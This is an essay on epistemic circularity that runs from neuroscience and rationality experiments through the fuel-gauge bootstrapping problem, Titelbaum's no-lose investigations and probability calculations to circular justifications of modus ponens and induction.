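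Anyone who accepts probability theory can therefore conclude that a monkey's brain keeps an approximate running total of the right quantity. This was a discovery, because the firing might have reflected only the final eye movement. Yang and Shadlen concede that closely related quantities would fit their data about as well, including a simpler estimate that gives each shape the same value wherever it comes in the sequence.

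The match is not evidence for probability theory itself, because the researchers used that theory to set the rewards, and a shape on a screen is evidence for red only because of those rewards. If the neurons had not followed the total, Yang and Shadlen would have concluded that these neurons did not compute it, and nobody would have given up the laws of probability. If they had instead rewarded the monkeys according to the last shape alone, and the neurons had come to track that shape, nobody would have decided that earlier evidence is irrelevant.

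The monkeys' mistakes illustrate the same point. Neither monkey learned the weights perfectly, and the neurons' firing reflected their errors as well as the true weights. Someone with the recordings but not the reward formula could work out how much weight each monkey gave each shape. To find out which weights were wrong, they would have to look at the formula or at which choices were rewarded.

### Cohen's defence of human reason

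If researchers have to supply the norm, perhaps no experiment could show that human reasoning is fundamentally faulty. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued this in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), responding to psychologists who drew "bleak implications" from their experiments. He found it odd that the students who did badly in the laboratory went on to run the institutions of modern civilisation.

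As Stich reconstructs it, Cohen's argument has four steps:

1. We judge norms of reasoning by our intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. The correct norms are therefore the simplest principles that agree with most of these intuitions.
3. A psychologist who describes people's underlying ability to reason must also look for the simplest principles that account for the same intuitions.
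4. The two sets of principles will be identical, so people's underlying ability cannot conflict with the correct norms.

Cohen took the idea of an underlying ability, or "competence", from linguistics. Native speakers of English make slips of the tongue and lose track of long sentences, but linguists do not conclude that the speakers don't know English. Cohen thought that errors in reasoning were also failures of performance, with causes such as inattention or limited memory. He accepted that some experiments reveal real illusions and that others reveal a lack of education. In the remaining cases, he thought, the experimenters had used the wrong norm or misapplied the right one. *Reason and Rationality* describes the opposite, pessimistic view that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on error-prone shortcuts.

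Stich replied that Cohen had assumed everyone has the same reasoning competence. English and Korean speakers differ greatly in linguistic competence, and people might differ in how they reason too. If they do, Cohen's method yields several sets of norms and no way to determine which is correct. If we said that each person's norms are right for that person, we would excuse any stupid inference that came naturally to someone. Adopting the majority's norms is no better, because most people might reason badly.

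Stich's example is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A pupil with the best score in the class on one test will probably do somewhat worse on the next, even if nothing about the pupil has changed. Many educated people find this counterintuitive at first, but they distrust their intuition once they learn that statisticians have good reasons to reject it. Stich therefore suggested that psychologists should judge people's reasoning by the principles that experts accept after reflection.

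Relying on expert opinion works well for regression, because statisticians agree about it. It helps less with the selection task, on which experts disagree. People also have to use reasoning to recognise an expert in reasoning. That is no reason to reject every expert, but it means that expert opinion cannot be the ultimate source of the norms.

Cohen's argument also has a simpler problem. If human competence agrees with the correct norms whatever people do in experiments, then people are guaranteed to pass any experimental test of competence. Cohen may have found a good reason to call normal adults "rational", but this is no evidence of how reliable their reasoning is, because reliability depends on performance. A pilot who regularly misreads the altimeter endangers the passengers even if the pilot's underlying competence is flawless.

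Many experiments on performance also rely on norms that are very hard to dispute. In one that Stich describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants descriptions of individuals. When the person described seemed unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, participants judged him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer but less likely to be a lawyer, which can't be right because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

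In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they were doing well or badly, then revealed that these scores had been decided in advance and showed them the instructions to prove it. Those told they were doing well still rated their ability more highly than those told they were doing badly. Calling this an error assumes only that people should stop relying on evidence once they know someone made it up. Cohen could call both results performance errors, but they still give people good reason to distrust their judgement in similar situations.

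### Normal brains and true beliefs

People do not always ask for a norm for judging reasoning when they hear about the brain. In *Because the Brain Agrees*, Plunkett, Lombrozo and Buchak studied how facts about brain activity affect people's confidence in a belief. Participants read about Michael, who held a scientific, religious or moral belief, such as that killing an innocent person is wrong, and then learned something about the brain activity connected with it. They said whether he would become more or less confident in the belief, and whether he should.

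In the first experiment, Michael learned that his belief had activated a fictional brain region, the "posterior striatum cortex". Participants reasonably thought that his confidence should rise when a reliable textbook linked the region to true beliefs and fall when it linked the region to false ones. But they also thought that his confidence should rise when the textbook linked the region only to beliefs of the same kind as his, such as moral beliefs.

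Plunkett and colleagues suspected that people had taken this to mean Michael's brain was working properly. In a second experiment, with 106 participants after exclusions, they stated that activity in the region was unrelated to whether a belief was true. A researcher then told Michael that the region was working either normally or abnormally. On average, participants still thought that being told it was working normally would and should make him more confident. Being told it was working abnormally had no reliable effect on their ratings in either direction.

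The third experiment left out the words "normal" and "abnormal". Some participants read that people with frequent "mini-seizures" in a certain brain region were more likely to share Michael's opinion, and expected him to become less confident. Others read about harmless-sounding "Type I neural activity" instead, and expected him to become more confident. Their answers about what Michael *should* do followed the same pattern, but the evidence was weaker. All three experiments asked about somebody else's beliefs, so people may respond differently to facts about their own brains.

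The participants' instinct has some merit. A person who fears that he is hallucinating has good reason to feel reassured by a normal brain scan if normal brains are usually right about what they perceive. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that treating normal function as a sign of truth requires substantial assumptions about how the brain evolved and develops. The second experiment explicitly ruled out a connection between normal function and truth, and even so, the word "normally" made the belief seem better supported to participants.

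In the third experiment, Michael accepted the claim in some versions of the story and rejected it in others. The researchers found no significant difference between the two. Readers apparently took "Type I neural activity" to support whichever opinion he already had, but a claim and its denial cannot both be true. A normal brain does not guarantee a correct answer either. About 96 percent of people fail the selection task by Wason's marking, and there is no reason to think anything is wrong with their brains.

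## A fuel gauge checked against its own readings

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented a driver named Roxanne as a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne has never tested her car's fuel gauge. It happens to be accurate, but she has no reason to think it is or isn't. She can't see into the tank, and she doesn't remember when she last filled it. A gauge is much simpler than a brain, so it is easier to see what goes wrong when someone uses it to check itself.

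In Barnett's *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2013), Roxanne looks at the gauge once a day for ten days. On Day One she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge's reading is correct.

On Day Two the gauge reads "1/4". Roxanne believes that the tank is a quarter full, and again infers that the reading is correct. By the end of Day Ten she has a list of ten correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Inferring a source's reliability from its past successes is called a track-record argument. Her argument is also bootstrapping, because her only evidence that each reading was correct was the reading itself.

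Hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge, but a reliabilist has trouble explaining why she hasn't. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so by the reliabilist's standard she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The third belief follows logically from the other two.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that the problem arises even if Roxanne doesn't generalise from ten days to all days. Suppose she knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then she can deduce from a single "correct" reading that it is always right.

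Barnett argues that it is very hard to let Roxanne believe the readings but not conclude that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge has five possible readings and a broken one picks among them at random, it will be right ten times in a row about once in ten million tries. Someone who justifiably believed that the gauge had just done this could hardly remain undecided about whether it works. Small risks of error add up, so someone who writes a long book may believe every sentence and still expect a mistake somewhere. But ten readings are too few for this to make much difference, since if each has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is still 99 percent. So either Roxanne may conclude that her gauge is reliable, or she should not have believed its readings.

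### The track record of the senses

Alston's survey of beliefs about goldfinches and trees is also a track-record argument, and it relies on perception to check perception. Alston points out that less direct arguments do too. They rely on the fact that the senses help people predict and control events, or that different observers usually agree. But people find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether others agree by listening to them.

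Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. His defence depends on the view that an ordinary perceptual belief is justified if it rests on how things look and the person has no strong reason to reject it. On that view, someone can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her without first being justified in believing that her senses are reliable. She takes their reliability for granted in practice, but she doesn't need a justification for doing so. The premises can therefore be justified before the conclusion is, and can then support it.

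Alston also argued against demanding more. Suppose a philosopher says that seeing a tree justifies someone in believing the tree is there only if they are also justified in believing that such experiences are trustworthy. By the same reasoning, they would need another justified belief, that the experience and the extra belief together are trustworthy, and so on without end. If the philosopher is willing to stop at some point, Alston saw no reason not to stop at the experience itself.

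Someone who notices that she is assuming her senses are reliable to argue that they are may well feel that the exercise is a "meaningless charade". Alston replied that her loss of confidence does not affect how well the premises support the conclusion. She might fail to draw the inference, but if she does, her belief will be justified whatever her misgivings.

In 1986 he thought that this circularity prevented people from justifying their beliefs only if they wanted to justify every premise by argument. If such a person is asked why she is entitled to believe that there was a tree, she has to cite the principle that beliefs based on visual experience are justified. If she is then asked to justify that principle, she has to cite the reliability of the senses, which is what she set out to show, so her argument becomes logically circular. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic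 Circularity?*, point out that nobody could justify every premise this way anyway, since it would take infinitely many beliefs.

Alston later became less satisfied with track-record arguments. In the passage about crystal balls that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compared such an argument to being offered "a stone instead of bread", because its conclusion holds only if the source is reliable. The encyclopedia finds this puzzling, because Alston had already granted that the argument could justify its conclusion without any "if". It suggests that he had two kinds of "showing" in mind, one that requires only a good argument from justified premises and one that requires convincing a particular audience. A circular argument can achieve the first, but not the second if the audience doubts the source.

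Lynch and Silva develop the second idea by arguing that rational persuasion requires offering people reasons they could recognise as reasons by their own standards. A person who is openly wondering whether her senses are reliable can't recognise their output as a reason. Alston's argument might justify her belief without helping her settle the question.

This complaint seems right. On Alston's account, the perceiver's argument justifies its conclusion, unlike the crystal gazer's, because only the perceiver's source is reliable. But anyone who could already tell which source is reliable would not need the arguments.

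The survey of goldfinches has an advantage over Roxanne's list because its check can find errors. The person who checks a sighting looks again and might see that the bird is a canary. Alston imagined a score of 97 percent, so a few of the beliefs must have failed the check. Roxanne would have given her gauge 100 percent whatever it read.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

Other philosophers thought that Alston had conceded far too much. In a 1995 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Fumerton wrote, "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" He said the same of memory and induction, and called such attempts pathetic. Fumerton was arguing against externalism, the view that a belief may be justified by something the believer has no way of knowing about, such as the reliability of her eyes. He reasoned that if externalism permits these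 arguments, it must be false.

His exclamation expresses a strong intuition rather than an argument, and an externalist could reject it. In 2002 Stewart Cohen showed that the trouble extends well beyond externalism. It affects any theory that rejects the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable. Such a theory allows what Cohen called basic knowledge, which people get from a source before they know it is reliable. They can then use that knowledge to work out that the source is reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

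Reliabilists allow basic knowledge, and so do many philosophers who think knowledge depends on evidence. They hold, for example, that a person can know it has rained because the street looks wet, without knowing that her evidence is a reliable sign of rain. If so, she too could compile a flawless record for her evidence by relying on it each time.

Easy knowledge does not require a track record. Barnett discusses someone who sees that a wall is red and infers that it is not a white wall under a red light. But a white wall under a red light would have looked exactly the same, so she can't rule that out just by looking at the wall and drawing this inference.

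One could avoid easy knowledge by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But this is half of the wheel that Sextus Empiricus described, and it threatens to make all knowledge impossible. James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to skepticism, and he preferred to accept bootstrapping. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, raises a different objection, that giving up basic knowledge over-intellectualises knowing. A toddler who sees a cup on the table seems to know where it is, although she has never considered whether eyesight is reliable.

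Ernest Sosa tried to get around the dilemma by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. "Animal knowledge" requires only a true belief from a reliable source, so the toddler has it. "Reflective knowledge" also requires a coherent view of one's sources and why they can be trusted. According to *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (Steup, 2019), Sosa's solution is that people first acquire a large stock of animal knowledge through perception, then infer from it that perception is reliable, which raises their perceptual knowledge to the reflective level.

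The distinction is useful, but Cohen and Van Cleve both objected that it adds a label to the result without changing the reasoning. Roxanne could still acquire animal knowledge about her tank, infer that the gauge is reliable, and then count her beliefs about the tank as reflective knowledge because they now fit with a belief about their source. *Reflective knowledge and epistemic circularity* also disputes Sosa's arguments that the circle in reflective knowledge is not vicious.

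Steup proposes that knowledge of what we perceive and knowledge that perception is reliable depend on each other at the same time, and considers this mutual dependence benign. If each had to come before the other, nobody could have either. But two things can depend on each other without one coming first, as two cards can lean together and hold each other up.

This answers the objection that the structure is impossible. It helps less with telling good sources from bad ones, since a crystal gazer's beliefs about the future and her belief that her crystal is reliable could support each other in the same way.

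### Sources that someone doubts

Bergmann's contrast between Tom, who doubted his senses, and Becky, who did not, depends on a general rule about which circular arguments are malignant. Bondy and Delaplante (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, retell another of Bergmann's examples. One juror doubts that a witness named Hank is trustworthy, but is completely reassured when another juror mentions overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy. This reasoning is as bad as that in Reid's comparison with the man who vouches for his own honesty.

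According to Bergmann, a circle is malignant whenever a person already seriously doubts the source, as the first juror does, or ought to doubt it. Serious doubt means either believing that the source is untrustworthy or suspending judgement about it. Such a doubt is an undercutting defeater for everything that comes from the source, including the evidence that was supposed to remove the doubt. For example, someone who suspects that she is colour-blind cannot reassure herself by noting that the grass looks green and is green. Bergmann considers the circle benign when the person has no such doubt and ought to have none.

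He also argues that anyone who rejects skepticism and accepts that some beliefs are justified without being inferred from others must accept some circular arguments. Bondy and Delaplante reply that skepticism has not been refuted. That is true, but it will not worry the many people who reject skepticism on other grounds.

Roxanne is a harder case for Bergmann because neither she nor anyone else has cast doubt on the gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable. If that makes her circle benign, his account permits a procedure that almost everybody rejects. He could reply that she should have suspended judgement, because she had no evidence either way. That is sensible for a gauge, but a person who has never looked for evidence that her senses are reliable has none either. If she should also suspend judgement, few benign circles will be left. Bergmann would need to find some further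 difference between the senses and gauges.

Bondy and Delaplante conclude that circular arguments of this kind never justify anything. They rely on a principle adapted from Stephen Wykstra, that an observation is no reason to believe a claim if things would have appeared the same had the claim been false. For example, someone with a heavy cold sniffs the milk. It doesn't smell sour to her, but sour milk wouldn't either, so she has learned nothing. Similarly, an argument from a source's track record can look exactly the same whether the source is reliable or not.

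The principle is good, and it explains what is wrong with Roxanne's list, but it doesn't support the word "never". Some sources would show signs of error if they were faulty, even to a person who had nothing else to check them against. Suppose a woman remembers five appointments for this week, and also remembers that four of them turned out to be on other days. Although she used her memory to test itself, she would be right to conclude that it is poor for appointments, because it failed a test it could have passed.

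### The no-lose test

Titelbaum builds a definition on this idea. An investigation of a claim is "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. Beforehand, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim.
2. She knows beforehand that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
3. She knows beforehand that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

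Titelbaum thinks that no correct theory of justification would permit an investigation like this, because a test can support a theory only if it could also count against it. This idea is familiar from Popper and goes back to Francis Bacon.

To show how strange a no-lose investigation is, Titelbaum tells a story about a king of England who hears a rumour that Giacomo, a visiting Italian jester, is a ladies' man. The king knows that the source is unreliable. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and convincingly invented if he isn't. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian nobles at court know the truth and would gladly expose him. Giacomo tells tales all evening, and all of them are true. But it would be absurd for the king to think he now has evidence for the rumour, because he ordered Giacomo to tell convincing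 tales whether or not the rumour was true.

Like the king, Roxanne knows in advance that she will believe whatever the gauge reads and count it as correct. In Titelbaum's example, Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel every day before she looks, so the readings contain no other clues. Otherwise she might notice that the level had risen overnight in a locked garage and suspect the gauge.

Vogel considered a diagnosis of this kind in 2000 and was not convinced. He pointed out that the process by which I know I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I am not, yet it gives me knowledge. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet the first condition, because whenever I am able to ask whether I am conscious, I am already justified in believing that I am. The objection also doesn't apply to an oil driller standing above a large deposit. The drill is bound to strike oil, but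 for all the driller knows, the hole could be dry.

Ruling out no-lose investigations has a price. Titelbaum describes four ways for a theory to do it:

- It can deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything.
- It can deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs, so that Roxanne could justifiably believe the readings but not that they are correct.
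- It can say, with Crispin Wright, that people are entitled to trust basic sources such as perception without any evidence. They then have this entitlement before they investigate, so the first condition fails. A fuel gauge is not a basic source, so Roxanne gets no such entitlement.
- It can say that people who lack justification for a belief are always in a position to notice that they lack it.

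How the last option works is less obvious. Suppose Roxanne finishes her ten days without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. If she can notice this, she can reason that the gauge must be unreliable, because by the third condition a reliable gauge would have given her justification. But the second condition rules out her acquiring evidence against the gauge, so she is certain to end up justified in believing it reliable. She can work this out before Day One, in which case she is already justified, and the first condition fails.

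Reliabilists usually dislike all four options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a further weakness in Wright's option. The main reason to grant the entitlement is that nobody could investigate anything without trusting some source. That is a good practical reason to trust perception, but it isn't evidence that perception is reliable.

Titelbaum does not claim to have found the only thing wrong with bootstrapping. People often object that Roxanne made no "independent" check, such as dipping a stick into the tank, but Titelbaum notes that they rarely explain what independence requires. One suggestion is that a check is independent partly because the investigator could notice a bad result.

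### The trouble with trusting an untested gauge

In Barnett's view, Roxanne went wrong on Day One, when she believed that the tank was full because an untested gauge read "full." She would have been just as unjustified if she had never gone on to draw a conclusion about the gauge, so the circularity itself is not the problem. Using an untested source to evaluate itself is one case of a more general mistake, believing an untested source about anything.

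Barnett refines this by considering how confident people should be. Suppose that a source answers yes-or-no questions, and that it is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing at random. The chance that its next answer is correct is then

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

Barnett calls this the source's expected reliability. A person who is 75 percent confident in each answer has no reason to think the source more reliable as the answers accumulate. If she is 90 percent confident in each of a long series of answers, she is treating the source as more likely to be perfect than to be guessing, even though she has gained no evidence for that.

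The same calculation reveals a subtler mistake. Charles knows that his barometer is at least 95 percent reliable, and he thinks it equally likely to be 95 percent reliable or perfect. For a hundred days he treats each reading as certain, and then he concludes from the barometer's flawless record that it is perfect. He was right to believe the readings, because he knew that the barometer was reliable. But he should have been only 97.5 percent confident in each, and his conclusion came from that excess confidence.

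Jonathan Weisberg recommended rejecting reasoning like Roxanne's altogether. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that this goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism from her example.

Barnett's puzzles about an imaginary island support the view that circularity is not the fault. Some islanders are knights, who always answer correctly, and the others are fools, who answer at random. A visitor named Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be either. She asks whether he is a knight, and he says yes. All knights would say this, but only half of the fools would, so his answer about himself raises the probability that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3.

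If the island has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, instead of fools, Carol learns nothing. A knave would also say that he was a knight, so the probability stays at 1/2. Her reasoning is equally circular on both islands, so how much she learns depends on how likely a bad source would have been to give the same answer.

Barnett's diagnosis fits Roxanne's case well, but it is difficult to extend to the senses. If people had to be justified in trusting their eyes before they could believe anything they saw, the circularity would return. Roxanne can ignore her gauge while she tests it, but nobody can set aside all of their perception, memory and reasoning to test them, because they would have nothing left to test them with.

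### How much a check is worth

Probability theory gives a way of measuring the value of a check:

odds after the check = odds before the check × P(result if the gauge is reliable) / P(result if the gauge is faulty).

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50 percent, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75 percent. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm Yang and Shadlen's monkeys were approximately adding up. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume that Roxanne starts out thinking her gauge is equally likely to be reliable or faulty.

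When Roxanne checks a reading against a belief she took from that same reading, the two are certain to match whether or not the gauge is reliable. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her confidence that the gauge is reliable stays at 50 percent. Repeating the check for ten days or ten thousand doesn't help, because each match only multiplies the odds by 1.

Suppose instead that she uses a dipstick, which is also imperfect. It agrees with a reliable gauge 95 percent of the time and with a faulty one 25 percent of the time. One agreement multiplies the odds that her gauge is reliable by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, which raises her confidence in it from 50 to 79 percent. A disagreement would lower it to about 6 percent. Before she dips the stick, she has a 60 percent chance of an agreement and a 40 percent chance of a disagreement, and the average of 79 and 6, weighted by these chances, is 50. For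 every check, the weighted average of the probabilities it could lead to equals the starting probability. So if no result could lower her confidence, no result could raise it, which is the idea behind Titelbaum's ban on no-lose investigations.

If the dipstick's errors on different days are unrelated, each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 3.8. Three agreements multiply them by about 55, which makes the gauge 98 percent likely to be reliable.

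But a check can be less independent than it appears. Perhaps one workshop supplied both the gauge and the dipstick, and calibrated them for a tank of the wrong shape. Suppose that if the gauge is faulty, there is an 80 percent chance that the dipstick has the same fault, and that in this case the two always agree. The probability that a faulty gauge gets three agreements is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.803.

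A reliable gauge gets three agreements with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. This is only 1.07 times the probability for an unreliable gauge, so the three agreements that would have made Roxanne almost certain that her gauge is reliable now raise her confidence from 50 to 52 percent.

| What Roxanne observes | Probability if reliable | Probability if faulty | Ratio | Chance that the gauge is reliable |
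|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten matches with her own beliefs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One agreement with an independent dipstick | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 79% |
| Three agreements with an independent dipstick | 0.857 | 0.016 | 55 | 98% |
| Three agreements, 80% risk of a shared fault | 0.857 | 0.803 | 1.07 | 52% |

More agreements would not solve her problem. However many there are, a faulty gauge has at least a 0.8 chance of producing them, and a reliable gauge has at most a chance of 1. The ratio can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the probability that the gauge is reliable can't rise above about 56 percent. To do better, she needs a check that is less likely to share the fault. If she reduced the risk of a shared fault from 80 to 10 percent, for instance by buying a dipstick from a different workshop, three agreements would raise the probability to 88 percent.

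A long run of perfect agreement would make it slightly less likely that the gauge is reliable. A sound dipstick that errs one time in twenty has a 40 percent chance of disagreeing with a reliable gauge at least once in ten checks, whereas a dipstick that shares the gauge's fault never disagrees with it. After ten agreements, the probability that the gauge is reliable falls to 43 percent. Nine agreements and one disagreement would be much better evidence for the gauge, because the disagreement would prove that the dipstick didn't share a fault with it, and the nine agreements would then make her almost certain that the gauge worked. For the same reason, Alston's imaginary score of 97 percent is in one respect more reassuring than a perfect score would have been.

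Even without a dipstick, Roxanne could learn a little about whether her gauge works by parking the car and reading the gauge twice, a minute apart. If it has five possible readings, a gauge that shows one at random will repeat its first reading only one time in five, while a working gauge will repeat it every time. If random readings were the only possible fault, a repeated reading would multiply the odds that the gauge works by 5, raising her confidence from 50 to 83 percent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Alvin Goldman that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice.

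The encyclopedia replies that vision might be systematically unreliable instead. Gauges can have this kind of fault too, such as a needle stuck at "full" that gives the same reading every time. If a faulty gauge is equally likely to be stuck or random, it has a 60 percent chance of repeating its reading, so one repetition raises Roxanne's confidence that the gauge is reliable only to about 63 percent. While the car stays parked, further readings can almost rule out the random fault but not the stuck needle, so her confidence can't rise above 67 percent.

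## Justifying a rule of inference by using it

Roxanne could at least test her gauge with a dipstick from another workshop. A similar check is hard to find for induction or for modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". An argument for a basic rule of deduction itself uses deduction, and all the evidence that induction works comes from the past. According to the circularity objection, neuroscience can't justify such rules without relying on them, but perhaps nothing else can either.

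### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a conversation about a short argument from Euclid:

- **A.** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further claim, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, as D, and asks why he should accept Z now. Some months later they have reached step 1,001, and several million steps remain.

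The Tortoise will agree to any statement of the rule, but he never uses it. If people had to accept as a premise that an inference was good before they could make it, nobody would ever finish an inference. Neuroscience would not help Achilles. If he showed the Tortoise a complete account of the neurons that carry out modus ponens, with proof that they never go wrong, the Tortoise would ask him to write it down as another premise and still not draw the conclusion.

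In Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian finds the same problem in everyday reasoning. He reads that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. The calendar says it is the 20th, so he concludes by modus ponens that she is playing. Suppose he were justified only if he could first know that his inference was valid. Even if he had a special insight that all inferences by modus ponens are valid, he would have to use modus ponens to conclude from it that this particular inference is valid.

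Yet a step's validity alone doesn't justify someone in taking it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that if x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ. Someone who always drew this conclusion about such numbers would never be wrong, but she wouldn't be justified without a proof or some other evidence. Boghossian concludes that the most basic reasoning must be "blind but blameless", meaning that people may engage in it without checking it first. But using a rule unchecked can't be blameless for every valid rule.

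### A proof of modus ponens

The truth-table defence of modus ponens amounts to a proof. The table makes "if P then Q" false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, sets out the proof in five steps, which in simplified form are:

1. Suppose that P is true and that "if P then Q" is true.
2. By the truth table, if P is true, then Q is true.
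3. P is true, so Q is true. (*This step uses modus ponens.*)
4. So if P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q is true.
5. P and Q could have been any statements, so modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood.

The Tortoise would stop at step 3, but for everyone else the proof seems to achieve something. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, points out that it uses modus ponens once and reaches a conclusion about every possible use of the rule. That achieves more than arguing "modus ponens is valid; therefore modus ponens is valid."

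Dogramaci argues that the gain is an illusion, and blames step 5. Consider the rule that if 99.999 percent of Fs are Gs, and m is an F, one may conclude that m is a G. This is a sensible rule, but it isn't valid. Ringo Starr is a person, and 99.999 percent of people are not Ringo Starr. Yet someone who had never thought of a counterexample could use the rule to "prove" that it is valid:

1. Suppose that m is an F and that 99.999 percent of Fs are Gs.
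2. So m is a G. (*This step uses the rule.*)
3. F, G and m could have been anything, so the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood.

Dogramaci accepts that a reasoner can use a sensible rule before knowing whether it is valid, but sees a problem when she then generalises. To know that the result holds in every case, she needs some prior reason to think that the rule she used cannot fail, which is what she was trying to prove. If so, only someone who already has such a reason can complete the proof of modus ponens. Dogramaci suggests that our knowledge of validity must ultimately come from something other than argument, perhaps intuition. Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what such an intuition is or how it could give us knowledge of logic.

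### Using induction to defend induction

David Hume argued that any attempt to justify induction from experience would be circular. The argument he had in mind is shorter than the proof of modus ponens. Let R be the rule "When most observed Fs have been Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets it out, the argument is:

1. Most observed inferences that follow R have been successful.
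2. So most inferences that follow R are successful. (*This step uses R.*)

John Stuart Mill defended a similar argument in the nineteenth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, critics objected that we have experience only of the past, and he replied that we have had plenty of experience of what was once the future. He knew that a long record could mislead, as it did when Europeans believed for fifty centuries that all swans were white. Mill's follower Alexander Bain concluded that the only reason to expect the future to resemble the past was practical, because nobody could pursue any goal without assuming this.

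Several twentieth-century philosophers thought that Mill's kind of argument could be rescued. In lectures in 1946, R. B. Braithwaite pointed out that R is not one of the premises. He thought that if R is a good rule and it is reasonable to believe the premises, then it is reasonable to believe the conclusion, even if the reasoner has never thought about R. Max Black added that people can learn that R has worked so far without already knowing that it always will, and that new successes can strengthen the case for it. James Van Cleve held that a reliable rule of induction can give people justified beliefs before they know it is reliable, much as Alston held about perception.

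*Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?* finds that all three defences only shift the burden of proof. The defences show that the argument is free of some well-known faults, but it could still have others. Black's point about new successes might explain how someone who already had grounds for trusting R could come to trust it more, but not where those grounds came from.

### Bad rules that support themselves

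The argument for induction is no better than a parallel argument for the opposite rule. A counter-inductivist, like the minds Yudkowsky imagined, expects past patterns to reverse. Her rule has usually failed, so she can use it to conclude that it will succeed next time.

Both rules could have failed their tests, so neither argument is a no-lose investigation. An inductivist would have had to conclude that induction was unreliable if it had usually failed, and a counter-inductivist would have had to abandon counter-induction if it had usually worked. We find it reassuring that induction is supported by its successes and counter-induction by its failures, but the counter-inductivist doesn't regard past success as a good sign.

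Removing the circularity would not help. Lecture notes on *The Problem of Induction* describe a proposal of Black's that arranges inductive rules in levels. The rules at each level are justified by an argument at the next level up, and the levels continue without end, so no rule is used to justify itself. But Brian Skyrms showed that a counter-inductivist can construct the same series of levels, with a counter-inductive argument at each one.

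The British philosopher Susan Haack found a similar problem for deduction. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of her book of that name, explains her example of a bad rule, "modus morons", which leads from "Q" and "if P then Q" to "P". If Paris is in Italy, it is in Europe; it is in Europe; therefore it is in Italy. Someone who reasons like this can defend it as follows:

1. Suppose that Q is true and that "if P then Q" is true.
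2. By the truth table, if P is true, then Q is true.
3. Q is true, so P is true. (*This step uses modus morons.*)

Step 3 is invalid, but Haack argued that we can't use this to show that the defence of modus ponens is better, because the question at issue is which of the two rules is valid. When critics tried to show that the rules are not on a par, she replied in *The Grounds of Logic* that she had never thought modus morons was a good rule, which is why it has that name. Her point was that we can't use this kind of defence to distinguish good rules from bad ones.

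In practice, someone who used modus morons would soon run into trouble, for instance by looking for Paris on a map of Italy. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes that a source should justify beliefs only if it fits well enough with a person's other sources, which would rule out crystal balls whose predictions don't come true. This requirement is a good way to catch modus morons, but it can't be the ultimate defence of logic, because noticing that two sources conflict already takes some logic.

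The most extreme bad rule comes from the logician Arthur Prior, who in 1960 invented a word, "tonk", that works like "and" and "or". It has two rules:

- From "A", infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer "B".

By these rules, "snow is white" implies "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", which implies "the moon is made of cheese". Romero Rodríguez explains that with tonk, people can prove anything in any logic that lets them chain inferences.

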